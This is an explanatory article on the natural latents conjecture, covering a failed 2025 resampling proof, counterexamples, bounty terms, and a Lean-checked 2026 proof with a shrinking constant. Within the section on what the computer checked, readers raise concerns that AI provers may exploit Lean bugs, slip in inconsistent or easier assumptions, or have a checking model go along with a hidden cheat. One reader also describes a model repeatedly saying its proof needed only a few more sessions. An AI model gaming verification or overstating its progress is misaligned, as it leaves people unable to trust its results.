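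Once all such values are merged, X₂ determines the latent completely. In the bathroom example, this would probably leave two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest. The result is a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 9ε. The argument shows that the Pareto-minimal latent exists but not how to find it.

The authors described the merging result as a "big and very welcome surprise". They had noticed it while simplifying their equations by assuming that one redundancy error was zero. They wrongly thought they had already proved that they could always make this assumption. When they optimised latents numerically without it, the results often lacked the structure that makes merging possible, so the second half of the proof needed the lemma.

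### The step that failed

The lemma's proof begins with a trick for making errors small, which is to replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error in the lemma by exactly p, so the ratios between the errors stay the same. If the lemma failed for any latent, it would also fail for latents with arbitrarily small errors, so it seemed enough to prove it for those. One reader wrote that this part "feels like magic" and that they were a little suspicious of it, though everything else made sense to them. The trick is correct, but the authors drew the wrong conclusion from it.

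They next replaced the KL divergence with something easier to handle. When two distributions are close enough, and the logarithms are natural ones,

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ(√p − √q)².

The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the square of the straight-line distance between two lists of square roots. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The authors found a detour with three legs, each at most √(ε/2) long on average, so the direct distance is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling that gives 9ε.

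Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who later ran the numerical search that produced the figure of 1.82, found the mistake. The approximation is accurate only if the ratio of p to q is close to 1, but the blanking trick shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

Their example has two outcomes. P gives the first outcome a probability of zp and Q gives it zq, and z shrinks towards zero. Here is what happens with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

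| z | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Exact divergence | Approximation | Exact ÷ approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.167 | 2.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0362 | 0.0162 | 2.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000362 | 0.000162 | 2.23 |

The divergence becomes tiny but remains more than twice the approximation. If the two probabilities are instead 0.1 and 0.09, the approximation is only about 2 percent too low.

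The authors didn't accept this at first. Gillen and Harwood had written that the first term the approximation leaves out doesn't vanish as z shrinks. The authors replied that it does, since the expansion multiplies it by the probability P. That is true, but the terms the approximation keeps shrink just as fast. For the first outcome in the table, the first omitted term is 60 percent as large as the quadratic term at every z. After looking at the code and reworking the algebra, the authors agreed that their scaling step didn't give the ratio they needed.

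### A fire alarm

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, which showed that the lemma itself was false, not just that its proof had a gap. In it, the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors, while the lemma allowed at most 9 times. The authors then changed the numbers in the code and found that increasing one parameter kept making the violation worse. Gillen and Harwood followed with an example in which the ratio goes to infinity, so no constant could replace the 9.

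The authors wanted a simpler counterexample that would show them what was going wrong, and a fire alarm provides one. X₁ records whether there is a fire, which has a small probability m. X₂ records whether the alarm rings. It rings for every fire, and false alarms are exactly as common as fires. Λ is a copy of X₁.

Λ mediates perfectly, and X₁ determines Λ exactly. The only error comes from inferring Λ from X₂ alone. The alarm rings with probability 2m, and when it does, one bit of uncertainty remains about whether there is a fire, so ε = 2m bits.

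Now resample Λ from the alarm. If the alarm is silent, Λ′ records no fire. If it rings, a fair coin toss decides. Λ′ therefore sometimes records a fire when there was only a false alarm. Somebody who knows that there was no fire would have thought this almost impossible, but somebody who also heard the alarm would have given it a probability of one half. The ratio between those two predictions grows without limit as fires become rarer:

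| Chance of a fire | Error before (bits) | Error after (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0052 | 2.6 |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.85 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 |
| 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 75 |

The lemma assumed that every combination of values has a positive probability, which isn't true here. But replacing the zeros with small enough probabilities barely changes the errors. Resampling from X₁ would have done no harm in this case, but that remedy fails if there are two independent alarms and the roles of X₁ and X₂ are swapped for one of them.

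None of this contradicts the April conjecture. The original Λ is already a deterministic natural latent of the kind the conjecture requires, with an error of 2m bits, and resampling was a bad way to look for one. Gillen reported that after about a week of searching for counterexamples to the conjecture itself, partly by hand, the best deterministic error had always been within a factor of 2 of the stochastic one.

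### Why both sides distrusted the counterexamples

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples in their own numerical work, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and had dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood, who had gone through the proof carefully and felt sure of every step, had the same reaction, and one of them spent a full day looking for the supposed bug in the code. They persisted because they hoped to prove a smaller constant and wanted numerical support for it first. They estimated that they spent about 20 hours on the proof before finding the flaw, followed by several days of checking.

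The suspicion was reasonable because standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ from 1. Two of the probabilities in the authors' modified code were 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. A divergence is often a small difference between much larger numbers, and with inputs like these, the rounding error can easily be larger than the divergence itself. Gillen and Harwood settled the question with sympy, a Python library that can calculate to as many digits as the user asks for. Sympy turned out to have a bug that occasionally dropped precision without warning, and they later switched to Mathematica.

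The lemma's announcement had also reported a numerical search for the worst distributions. The largest resampled error it found was about 4 times the sum of the two original errors, which the authors read as an upper limit of about 8ε. This fitted well with a proven bound of 9ε. But the fire alarm example reaches a ratio of 4 when there is one fire in 50,000, and rarer fires push the ratio higher. The search may have found a maximum near 4 only because it didn't try small enough probabilities.

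Another search had divided by the sum of all three errors, including mediation, and found a ratio of about 1. Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample to this too, with a ratio of 9.77. The authors got only about 3.4 when they ran it, because they divided by the total error while Gillen and Harwood divided by the largest. Both figures were well above what the authors had expected.

### Running repairs

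Wentworth and Lorell posted updates in the comments as they worked. By the fourth update, they were more than 80 percent confident that they had found a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They were simplifying the counterexamples and also asking whether the KL divergence was the right way to measure error.

Their first alternative was to average over the latent before calculating the divergence, so that only predictions about the observed variables were compared. This appealed to them because errors would always concern something observable. Gillen asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial, and it does. Those conditions concern how Λ depends on X₁ and X₂, so averaging over Λ removes everything they test, and the error is always zero.

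Another reader worried that mediation errors for different values of the latent might cancel out, and they can. For example, if Λ records whether two fair coins match, the usual mediation error is one bit, but averaging over Λ makes the coins look independent, so the new error is zero.

The authors also tried to keep the KL divergence and prove something weaker. Call the original distribution P. Let Q be the distribution in which Λ depends only on X₁, let S be the one in which it depends only on X₂, and let R be the result of imposing both restrictions one after the other. They conjectured that errors of this kind add up, for a much wider class of conditions than these two. Lorell refuted the most general version numerically. After some work with a language model, they proved the version for redundancy:

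D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

In the fire alarm example, with the restrictions imposed in the order that matches the resampling, the left side is about 1.7m bits and the right side is 2m bits.

This inequality is correct, but it doesn't fix the lemma. It bounds the surprise of somebody who predicts with R when the data come from P. The lemma needs a bound for data from the resampled distribution, which means bounding D(Q‖R) if one resamples from X₁. KL divergence isn't symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the first bound doesn't generally imply the second, even up to a constant.

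### The Jensen-Shannon version

On 31 October, Lorell proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. If M = (U + V)/2, then

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

The divergence stays the same if U and V are swapped. It can't exceed one bit, because M gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose U or V and then draws a sample from the chosen distribution, the divergence is the amount of information the sample reveals about the coin toss.

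Most usefully for the proof, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality. Write ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med for the JS divergences from P to Q, from P to S, and from P to the distribution that satisfies mediation. The square-root distance from Q to S is at most √ε₁ + √ε₂, and the distance from S to R is at most √ε₁. Adding the legs shows that a latent resampled from X₁ has these errors:

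- zero for the redundancy condition that resampling satisfies exactly,
- at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for the other redundancy condition,
- at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)² for mediation.

If all three original errors equal ε, the last two limits are both 9ε, the same factor as in August. Lorell also gave a simpler but looser limit of five times the sum of the three errors.

The fire alarm example causes no problem under the new measure, because the error is about 0.62m bits before resampling and 0.56m afterwards, however rare fires are. If Λ′ records a false alarm as a fire, that record still looks almost impossible to somebody who knows only that there was no fire, but the new measure limits the penalty for that surprise.

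Lorell tested the limits numerically on three binary variables and found no violation. A commenter asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a search for counterexamples, which also found none. As a control, the commenter made the same request for the August lemma, once in the same conversation and once in a new one, and the model reported counterexamples both times. The commenter hadn't read the code, so this isn't strong evidence for the new theorem. But the results suggest that a low-effort automated search in August might at least have cast doubt on the lemma.

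### Whether a new measure means a new problem

Lorell wrote that the Jensen-Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc compared with the KL divergence, that he and Wentworth weren't sure whether to switch, and that they wanted a better justification for whichever measure they used. He did not claim to have repaired the August proof.

Readers disagreed about this. One objected to choosing a divergence because it is symmetric. They argued that KL divergence is asymmetric for a good reason, since it measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Someone asked what this could mean for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. Another reader defended KL divergence for this research because it measures how much worse a mind predicts when it uses a simplified model, and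 minds should prefer models that make their predictions only slightly worse. Gillen had said in the earlier thread that he liked the existing form of the errors and wasn't sure a change was necessary.

A further comment explained why the measures behave so differently. The lemma's assumption uses an average over the original distribution, so it hardly constrains combinations that are rare there. Resampling can make those combinations much more common, and the conclusion uses an average over the new distribution. One such combination is Λ′ recording a fire during a false alarm, which had zero probability before resampling.

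Switching from KL divergence to Jensen-Shannon divergence would have changed the bounty problem. With one fire in 10¹¹, the error after resampling is about 33 times larger under KL than under Jensen-Shannon, and the factor grows as fires become rarer, so no fixed constant turns a Jensen-Shannon bound into a KL bound. The rest of the August proof also relied on the exact form of the KL errors, so somebody would have had to redo the Pareto and merging steps. The authors kept the April conjecture in terms of KL, so the problem didn't change for anyone still working on it.

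### What happened to the $500

The authors closed the bounty with a bound of 9ε, making the judgement call about larger bounds in their own favour, although they expected to reduce the 9 to about 4. An entrant with the same bound could reasonably have cited this as a precedent.

Wentworth and Lorell had no independent referee, and the comments under the proof were mostly congratulations and questions. They would presumably have paid an outsider who submitted the same argument, since they believed every step of it. The terms didn't cover mistakes found after payment. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait would have been more than long enough to catch this flaw, which surfaced after about eight weeks.

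On 22 August the authors added a notice to the April announcement saying that they had solved the problem themselves and would accept a $500 bonus for doing so. They later added "Nope, nevermind." This clearly withdrew the claim. It probably also reopened the offer, but they didn't say so, and an entrant would have been wise to ask before starting work.

In December 2025, the May announcement still carried a notice that the April bounty "has now been claimed. (By us.)" Anyone who read both pages would have found the same $500 withdrawn on one and apparently available again on the other.

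The posts containing the mathematics were slower to change. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* still had no correction at the top in June 2026. It now opens with a note that one step was invalid and a pointer to a new proof. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* still opened with the false theorem and no warning in August 2026, so a reader who skipped the comments could easily have used it.

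There is no sign that Gillen and Harwood received any of the money. They had planned to try for the bounty as part of a research project, but the authors published a proof just before the project began, so Gillen and Harwood studied that proof instead. They refuted one of its lemmas, which the April terms didn't cover. The authors thanked them publicly, and Lorell did so again in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026). Their work saved the authors from building on a false result, and was arguably worth more than many of the partial answers that ARC had paid for.

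### The September paper

On 4 September 2025, while they still believed the proof, the authors published their rewritten paper on natural latents. It uses only the deterministic definition, and they said in the accompanying post that the August theorem let them do this without losing generality. They later added an update saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

The paper's theorems still hold, because their proofs rely on a few general rules about how errors add up and never use resampling. If two observers have deterministic natural latents, the theorems still guarantee that the observers can translate between those latents.

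When the proof failed, the authors lost their reason for thinking that the guarantee applies widely enough. The bias of a die, one of the paper's informal examples, meets the deterministic definition only after rounding. The August theorem would have ensured that some such simplification is always possible with only a modest loss. Without it, the deterministic definition, though cleaner, might exclude too many realistic models, which was the worry that had led the authors to offer the bounty.

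## The machine-checked proof of August 2026: a true theorem with a large constant

After finding the flaw in the 2025 proof, Gillen and Harwood kept working part-time on the natural latents conjecture. In January 2026 they reported that they still believed it but couldn't prove it. Seven months later Lorell announced a proof that language models had helped to write and a computer had checked. It shows that the error grows by at most a fixed factor, but that factor is large, at 1771.

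### Two coins that disagree 11 times in 100

The January report, which the two published as Alfred and Jeremy, compares the total error of the best deterministic latent with that of the best stochastic one. The worst ratio they found, 1.818, occurs when X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that disagree about 11 times in 100. Here are the errors of three latents for those coins, in bits:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
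|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A noisy latent | 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.275 |

The noisy latent matches the coins 95 times in 100 when they agree, and is a fresh coin toss when they disagree. Every deterministic latent has a total error of at least 0.50, so this pair of coins alone shows that the conjecture needs a constant of at least 1.8 if the errors are summed.

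Gillen and Harwood nearly proved that 1.82 is the worst ratio for all pairs of fair coins. If the coins agree only slightly more often than chance, the constant appears to be the best latent of either kind, and the ratio is 1. For stronger correlations, the best noisy latents in their searches all had the form in the table, with a single number left to choose. The algebra program Mathematica found that number as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They then showed that every small change to the latent increases its total error. They had not ruled out a very different noisy latent with a lower total error, which would make the ratio worse.

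They had no such result for other distributions. One attempt treated a noisy latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's redundancy error is at most the average of the errors of its parts. But a proof needs a bound in the other direction, showing that mixing can't reduce the error too much. The inequalities they found for this gave a factor that could grow without limit.

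They had tried and failed to find a worse ratio, the conjecture was true in the zero-error case, and it seemed to hold under the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. They also guessed that an automated theorem prover might "crack it in the next year or two".

### What Lorell proved

Lorell spent about a month experimenting with ways of using language models to state the problem in Lean and prove it there. He announced the result on 11 August 2026. Write Δ for the deterministic latent. The theorem concerns any two observed variables with finitely many values, and gives a Δ that is an exact function of the pair. For every other latent Λ,

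I(X₁;X₂|Δ) + H(Δ|X₁) + H(Δ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)],

with C = 1771. The same C works for every distribution, however many values the variables have.

Lorell noted that this form is stronger than what he and Wentworth had originally wanted. One Δ is good enough for every Λ, whereas the April conjecture would have allowed a different Δ for each. This first improvement follows automatically, because finitely many outcomes can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and the grouping with the lowest total works for every Λ. The theorem also gives a Δ with no noise, while the April definition allowed a little.

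Lorell did not write the proof out in prose. He said it wasn't fit for "even impolite human company" and that he had not gone over its internals very carefully. A reader asked why such a simple conjecture was so hard to prove, and whether some intermediate theory was missing or the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell had no idea, but he hoped a simpler proof would explain it.

Without Lean, few people would have had reason to believe him. Another reader had spent about two weeks prompting Fable, an Anthropic model, to prove the same conjecture, and had got a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant. The reader asked for a formal version but gave up after another week of being told that it needed only a few more sessions. By then the model had found and fixed dozens of flaws, and the reader couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid.

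### From the sum to the largest error

The April 2025 terms limited each error separately, whereas Lorell's theorem limits their sum. If each of Λ's three errors is at most ε, the sum of Δ's errors is at most 3Cε. None of Δ's errors can be negative, so each is also at most 3Cε, which is 5,313ε when C = 1771. Wentworth and Lorell had said that 2ε or 3ε would be fine.

The conversion also works in reverse. If the largest error grows by a factor of at most K, the sum grows by a factor of at most 3K. The choice of measure therefore doesn't affect whether a finite constant exists, and one does. No family of distributions makes the necessary constant grow without limit, whereas one did for the August 2025 lemma. The result also restores some of Wentworth and Lorell's justification for using only deterministic latents in their September 2025 paper.

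How much they regained depends on the size of the errors. For the 1,000 rolls of the loaded die, the latent that specifies which sixteenth of the range contains q has a total stochastic error of about 0.7 bits. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1,240 bits. That bound is useless, because the rolls, recorded as six or not six, can't contain more than 1,000 bits, and a constant latent has an error of only 3.4 bits. But if two volumes of gas have a natural latent whose errors are each at most a billionth of a bit, the theorem limits the deterministic latent's errors to about five millionths of a bit, which is still tiny.

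The theorem easily meets most of the April terms. The bound is proportional to ε, so it shrinks to zero with ε, and it holds for both large and small errors. The errors are the same KL divergences that the announcement used, so Lorell didn't have to change the problem, as he would have had to with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The proof was also checked by computer, a far stricter standard than the authors' earlier posts required.

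Only the size of the bound is in doubt. The authors had said that a much larger bound might be a "judgement call", and in August 2025 they decided in their own favour on a bound of 9ε. A bound of 5,313ε is about 590 times as large. An outsider submitting it could have argued that it settles whether the two kinds of latent are equivalent in principle, and the authors could have replied that they wanted a theorem they could apply to things like dice.

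### What the computer checked

Lean's kernel had checked every step of Lorell's proof, but not whether the formal statement matched the one he intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, calls this match the one thing that a proof assistant cannot guarantee. It also separates translating a statement into Lean from finding a proof of it. Similarly, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Compilation* that benchmarks for theorem proving start from a fixed formal statement, while anyone who begins with ordinary language has to produce the formal statement too.

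KL divergence shows how a translation into Lean can go wrong. Lean's standard mathematical library defines both the logarithm of 0 and any number divided by 0 as 0. If somebody copied the formula Σ p log₂(p/q) literally into Lean and applied it to the box of biased coins, with Q as the theory that the two coins always agree, the result would be −0.23 bits, because each disagreement would contribute zero to the sum. The true divergence is infinite, because the coins sometimes disagree. A theorem about the Lean quantity could be correctly proved and still not be about KL divergence. Conditional mutual information avoids this problem, because the probability it divides by is zero only for events that never happen.

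A contradictory assumption can do even more damage, because anything follows from a contradiction. Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's chat that an AI system might exploit a bug in Lean or place inconsistent variables before the theorem. He thought such cases had been rare so far. A formal result can also be valid but weaker than its name suggests. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results from the literature and labels 19 of them as weaker than the theorems they are named after.

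Readers of Lorell's announcement raised the same concern. One thought it plausible that the AI had proved something other than what Lorell intended, and said this could happen even when a proof is short and easy to follow. Another had seen AI systems add assumptions that made the task easier.

One reader had two AI models, Sol and Opus, look for exploits and compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, and they found nothing wrong. The reader joked that the result was probably real unless the models were conspiring. Somebody replied that even without a conspiracy, a model that reads another model's text might slip into the same frame of mind, and if the writer had been hiding a cheat, the checker might go along with it. This makes a second AI system a weak safeguard if it reads everything the first one wrote.

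### A second formal statement

Much better evidence came from a reader who had translated the conjecture into Lean before Lorell's announcement, without seeing his version or using AI. After the announcement, the reader proved that independent statement using Lorell's files and a small amount of additional code to bridge the differences.

The bridging code couldn't have succeeded if Lorell's files proved only something weaker than the reader's statement, though it might have failed for some harmless reason. The code would have had to prove any extra assumption in Lorell's version or do without it, and if one of his definitions had been too weak, it would have had to derive the stronger one. The two people might still have made the same mistake independently, but that is less likely than one person overlooking an error in a machine-written file. Another reader who checked Lorell's statement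 and definitions directly also thought they were correct.

The reader also ran the result through Comparator, a tool designed to resist deliberate tricks better than Lean's ordinary checks. Comparator needs what Rute calls a challenge file, which states the theorem and, in place of a proof, has the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This fixes the theorem so that a solver can't quietly change it. In December 2025 Rute described Comparator as a beta version at best and didn't know whether anyone used it. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems now requires every solution to pass Comparator's tests, though the proof needn't be readable.

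Wentworth and Lorell could have attached a challenge file to their April 2025 announcement, but they would first have had to decide which values of C to accept, which their discretion clause left open. A proof with C = 1771 would have passed if the file required only that some C exist. If the file had specified C = 3, that proof would have failed, and so would one with C = 9, which they were happy to accept four months later.

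Stating a target formally also can't settle which of several reasonable definitions deserves the name. Chow (2025) makes this point about groups, which mathematicians can define in set theory or type theory, with many variants of each. He doubts that formal versions capture everything mathematicians mean by "group".

The problem arose in practice when a reader extended Lorell's theorem. Using mainly GPT-5.6, the reader proved a bound for any number of observed variables and announced that they had looked at the formal statements and were happy with them. They then noticed that the proof covered only weak natural latents, for which an observer needs all but one of the observed variables to learn the latent's value. They had meant strong natural latents, for which any one variable is enough. Lorell's theorem had not revealed the difference because it involves only two variables, and leaving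 one out leaves just one, so the two definitions agree. The reader later added bounds for strong natural latents and for the cases in between.

### A stricter theorem, and why it is false

The use of sums also bothered a reader working on the theorem, because Δ could be much worse than Λ at mediation and make up for it with better redundancy. The reader wanted a theorem in which Δ mediates at least as well as Λ and its redundancy errors are at most a multiple of Λ's.

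A second reader, who said that the mathematics was above their head, posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy that is wrong one time in ten, a pair known as a doubly symmetric binary source. Each variable leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, and their mutual information is 0.531 bits. Let Λ equal X₁ one time in a hundred and otherwise be blank.

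Λ is nearly always blank, so it reduces the mediation error by only 1%, from 0.531 to 0.526 bits. Its two redundancy errors are 0.0047 bits and zero. If Δ must also have a mediation error of at most 0.526 bits, a constant narrowly fails, because its error is 0.531 bits.

Every other Δ is expensive. Put the four possible outcomes at the corners of a square, so that neighbouring corners share the result of one coin:

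| | X₂ heads | X₂ tails |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁ heads** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **X₁ tails** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A deterministic latent Δ divides the corners into groups. If Δ isn't constant, at least two sides must have their two corners in different groups, because a ring has to be cut at least twice to break into two pieces. If Δ separates the corners of the top side, where X₁ is heads, somebody who sees only X₁ can't tell which group the outcome is in. X₁ is heads half the time, and the remaining uncertainty is then 0.469 bits, so this side adds 0.235 bits to the redundancy error. Two such sides add 0.469 bits, which is 100 times the redundancy error of Λ. If Λ reveals X₁ one time in a million, the ratio is a million, and it grows without limit as Λ reveals X₁ less often, so the stricter theorem is false for any constant.

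The reader who had wanted it agreed that it was false. But it fails only narrowly in this example. If the theorem allowed Δ, say, 10 percent more mediation error than Λ, the constant would qualify, and its redundancy errors are zero. The example doesn't contradict Lorell's version either, since Λ's errors add up to 0.530 bits and the constant's to 0.531.

Opus 5 traced the difference to random mixing. A stochastic latent can use one deterministic latent some of the time and another the rest of the time to reach any compromise between their errors, but a deterministic latent cannot mix in this way. Opus 5 suggested a different strengthening, which multiplies the mediation error by a weight w on both sides of the inequality before adding. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. It already implies a bound for any other weight, but the constant worsens as w moves away from 1, to Cw for weights above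 1 and C/w for weights below. A single constant for all weights would be an improvement. Meanwhile, the reader was considering a weaker form of their own version and planned to write it up.

The square also has a consequence for the 2ε and 3ε in the April terms. If the coins disagree 17.4 percent of the time, each leaves two thirds of a bit of uncertainty about the other, and a constant has a mediation error of one third of a bit. Any other exact function of the coins has redundancy errors that add up to at least two thirds of a bit, so the larger is at least one third. But a noisy latent like the one in the January example, matching the coins about 90 percent of the time when they agree, has no error above 0.092 bits, and one third of a bit is about 3.6 times that.

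A bound of 3ε on the largest error is therefore impossible for latents with no noise. The April definition permitted a little noise, which can reduce the largest error in this example to about 0.283 bits, still slightly more than 3ε (0.276 bits here). Unless some other noisy latent does better, a 3ε bound was also impossible under the original terms.

### From 1771 to below 7

Lorell didn't explain where 1771 came from, because he expected to replace it soon. He thought the true constant was about 2 and mentioned 1.838, a number that kept appearing in his tests. Readers started competing to reduce it, mostly with the help of language models. The last column converts each result into the terms of the April bounty:

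| Constant for the sum of errors | Limit on the largest error |
|---|---|
| 1771 (Lorell) | 5,313ε |
| 698 | 2,094ε |
| 517 | 1,551ε |
| 96 | 288ε |
| below 7 | below 21ε |

A reader used Fable to reduce the constant to 698, and the check of that result shows what carefully checking a Lean proof involves. Opus 5 rebuilt the project from a clean copy in 8,734 steps. It confirmed that no gap marked "sorry" remained and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. It also noticed that the new constant was in a separate theorem, while the two main theorems the project offered to users still had 1771. The proof was valid, but someone who read the headline and then used a main theorem would have got the old constant.

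The constant had fallen to 96 by late August. Alexis Olson then combined the work of Lorell and two other contributors into a proof with a constant below 7, and checked it in Lean. A constant of 7 is still too large for the dice, because it allows a total error of 4.9 bits, more than the constant latent's 3.4. A constant of 2 would allow only 1.4.

Other readers looked for distributions that force the constant to be large. One doubted the figure of 1.838 and soon claimed a proof that C must be above 1.937. Further claims of 1.948 and 1.96 followed, and somebody wondered whether the true value was exactly 2. According to a later proof, which uses a distribution on 30 points arranged in a circle, it is higher than 2. That proof, which isn't in Lean, uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number so that rounding can't produce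 a false result.

These distributions have more values than the pairs of coins Gillen and Harwood had studied most thoroughly. The worst case lay outside the range the program had explored, as it had with the numerical search that had seemed to support the August 2025 lemma. The binary case is much better understood, and Olson published a proof of it with a factor of 2, both in Lean and on paper.

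One reader set up a market on Manifold, a prediction-market site, about how low the constant would get by the end of September 2026. The rules allowed two more weeks for verifying proofs, so someone could still confirm a smaller value in early October.

### Why the size still mattered

A reader asked how small C had to be, and whether 500 was any different from 1771 for the authors' purposes. The reply was that smaller was better, mainly because the proof would explain more. If the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem. Another reader promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

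Olson's proof with a constant below 7 comes with a blueprint, a document that sets out the argument in ordinary mathematical language alongside the Lean code. Readers can start with that or with the paper proof of the binary case. Lorell also wanted a constructive proof, which would show how to build Δ from a given distribution, not only that Δ exists.

Nobody is known to have received the $500. Lorell didn't mention the bounty when he announced the theorem, and none of the people who improved the constant is known to have claimed it publicly. Several of them would have had to share it, which the May 2025 terms allowed but the April terms did not. The money was probably never the main attraction. ARIA, a British government research agency, had funded Harwood's work on the problem. One of the most active contributors said they had enjoyed the challenge, but didn't think the theorem was especially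 important for the wider research programme. They said they had used many tokens on it but little of their own time.

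## Why a counterexample is usually easier to settle than a proof

The usual explanation is that a claim about every case is false if it fails in one, so the judge of a counterexample has to check only that case. Gillen and Harwood refuted the resampling lemma of August 2025 with one probability distribution. A proof has to cover every case, and one bad step can invalidate it, as Wentworth and Lorell discovered eight weeks after they published the lemma. Lorell took about a month to prove the natural latents conjecture with language models, and few people could have checked the result without Lean.

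A counterexample can be short enough for anyone to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an article by Melissa Lee about a tiny social media post that declared the Jacobian conjecture false. The conjecture concerns lists of polynomial formulas that turn n numbers into n new ones. Roughly, it is the claim that if such a list stretches volume by the same nonzero factor at every point, other polynomial formulas can reverse it. A refutation could fit in a post because a reader would only have to calculate that factor and confirm that two different inputs give the same output.

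Few of the alignment bounties are this simple, because most of their problems combine "for every" with "there exists".

### What a refutation has to show

Negating a claim that contains several "for every" and "there exists" phrases means replacing each phrase with the other, keeping the variables in the same order, and negating the condition that follows. For example, Ana conjectured that for every n there exists a doubling number r in the right range. The negation is that there exists an n for which every doubling number r is outside that range.

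The table does the same for the other problems. Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε, and Δ is a deterministic one.

| Problem | Claim | What a refutation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling lemma | For every distribution and every redund with error ε, the resampled version has an error of at most 9ε | Some distribution and redund where the error is larger |
| April 2025, factor fixed at 3 | For every distribution and every Λ, some Δ has errors of at most 3ε | Some distribution and Λ for which every Δ fails |
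| April 2025, factor left open | Some C works for every distribution and every Λ, through some Δ | For every C, some distribution and Λ for which every Δ fails |
| Maximal redund, factor fixed | For every two variables, some Ω covers every redund Γ and has small errors itself | Some two variables for which every Ω has a large error or misses some Γ |
| ARC's first matrix question | Some fast algorithm is right about every matrix | Every fast algorithm is wrong about some matrix |
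| ELK | Some training strategy gives an honest reporter in every possible world | Every strategy fails in some world |

A refuter has to prove each claim in the last column that contains "every." The resampling lemma's entry has no "every" because Wentworth and Lorell had specified how to build the new latent and how much its error could grow. A refuter could write down a distribution, calculate the errors before and after resampling, and divide the second by the first.

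With the factor fixed at 3, a single distribution can also refute the April conjecture, but only together with a proof that every Δ fails on it. This proof is easy if the observed variables are two coins and Δ is an exact function of them, because the coins have four joint outcomes and there are only 15 ways to group them. Checking all 15 confirms that a factor of 3 is too small for exact functions if the coins disagree 17.4 percent of the time. The same check shows that no exact function does better than A∧B, the late addition to the list, on the XOR example from the April comments.

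Listing the candidates soon becomes impractical. Two variables with three values each have nine joint outcomes and 21,147 possible groupings of those outcomes. With four values each, there are more than ten billion groupings. The April definition also let Δ contain a little noise, which makes the number of candidates infinite. A refuter then has to prove an inequality for every Δ, so the counterexample includes a proof, which can contain a mistake.

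Information theorists face the same difficulty. Liu and Huang (2026) refuted a conjecture about Marton's inner bound, a formula for the rates at which one transmitter can send separate messages to two receivers. According to the conjecture, the best constructions for a related optimisation problem always have a simple structure called Markov. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Liu and Huang found two counterexamples, both small channels with three possible inputs. To show that these were counterexamples, they had to prove that a construction without the Markov structure beats every construction that has it.

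If the author leaves C open, a single distribution can't refute the conjecture, because someone can always propose a larger C. The refuter needs a family of distributions whose ratio grows without limit, as in the fire alarm example when fires become ever rarer. Lorell's theorem rules out such a family for the April conjecture, so nobody could have refuted it for every C. A refutation for C = 3 was probably possible, but it might have earned little.

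The open factor also helps whoever is trying to prove the conjecture, since they can choose C themselves. Lorell chose 1771.

### Problems with more than one turn

One can read the alternating phrases as turns in a game. In the April problem, the refuter must choose a Λ before the other side picks a Δ. In the maximal redund problem, the refuter fixes the observed variables, the other side proposes an Ω, and the refuter then looks for a Γ that Ω misses. Moving last is an advantage, and the hundred noisy copies gave the refuter a hundred redunds to choose from.

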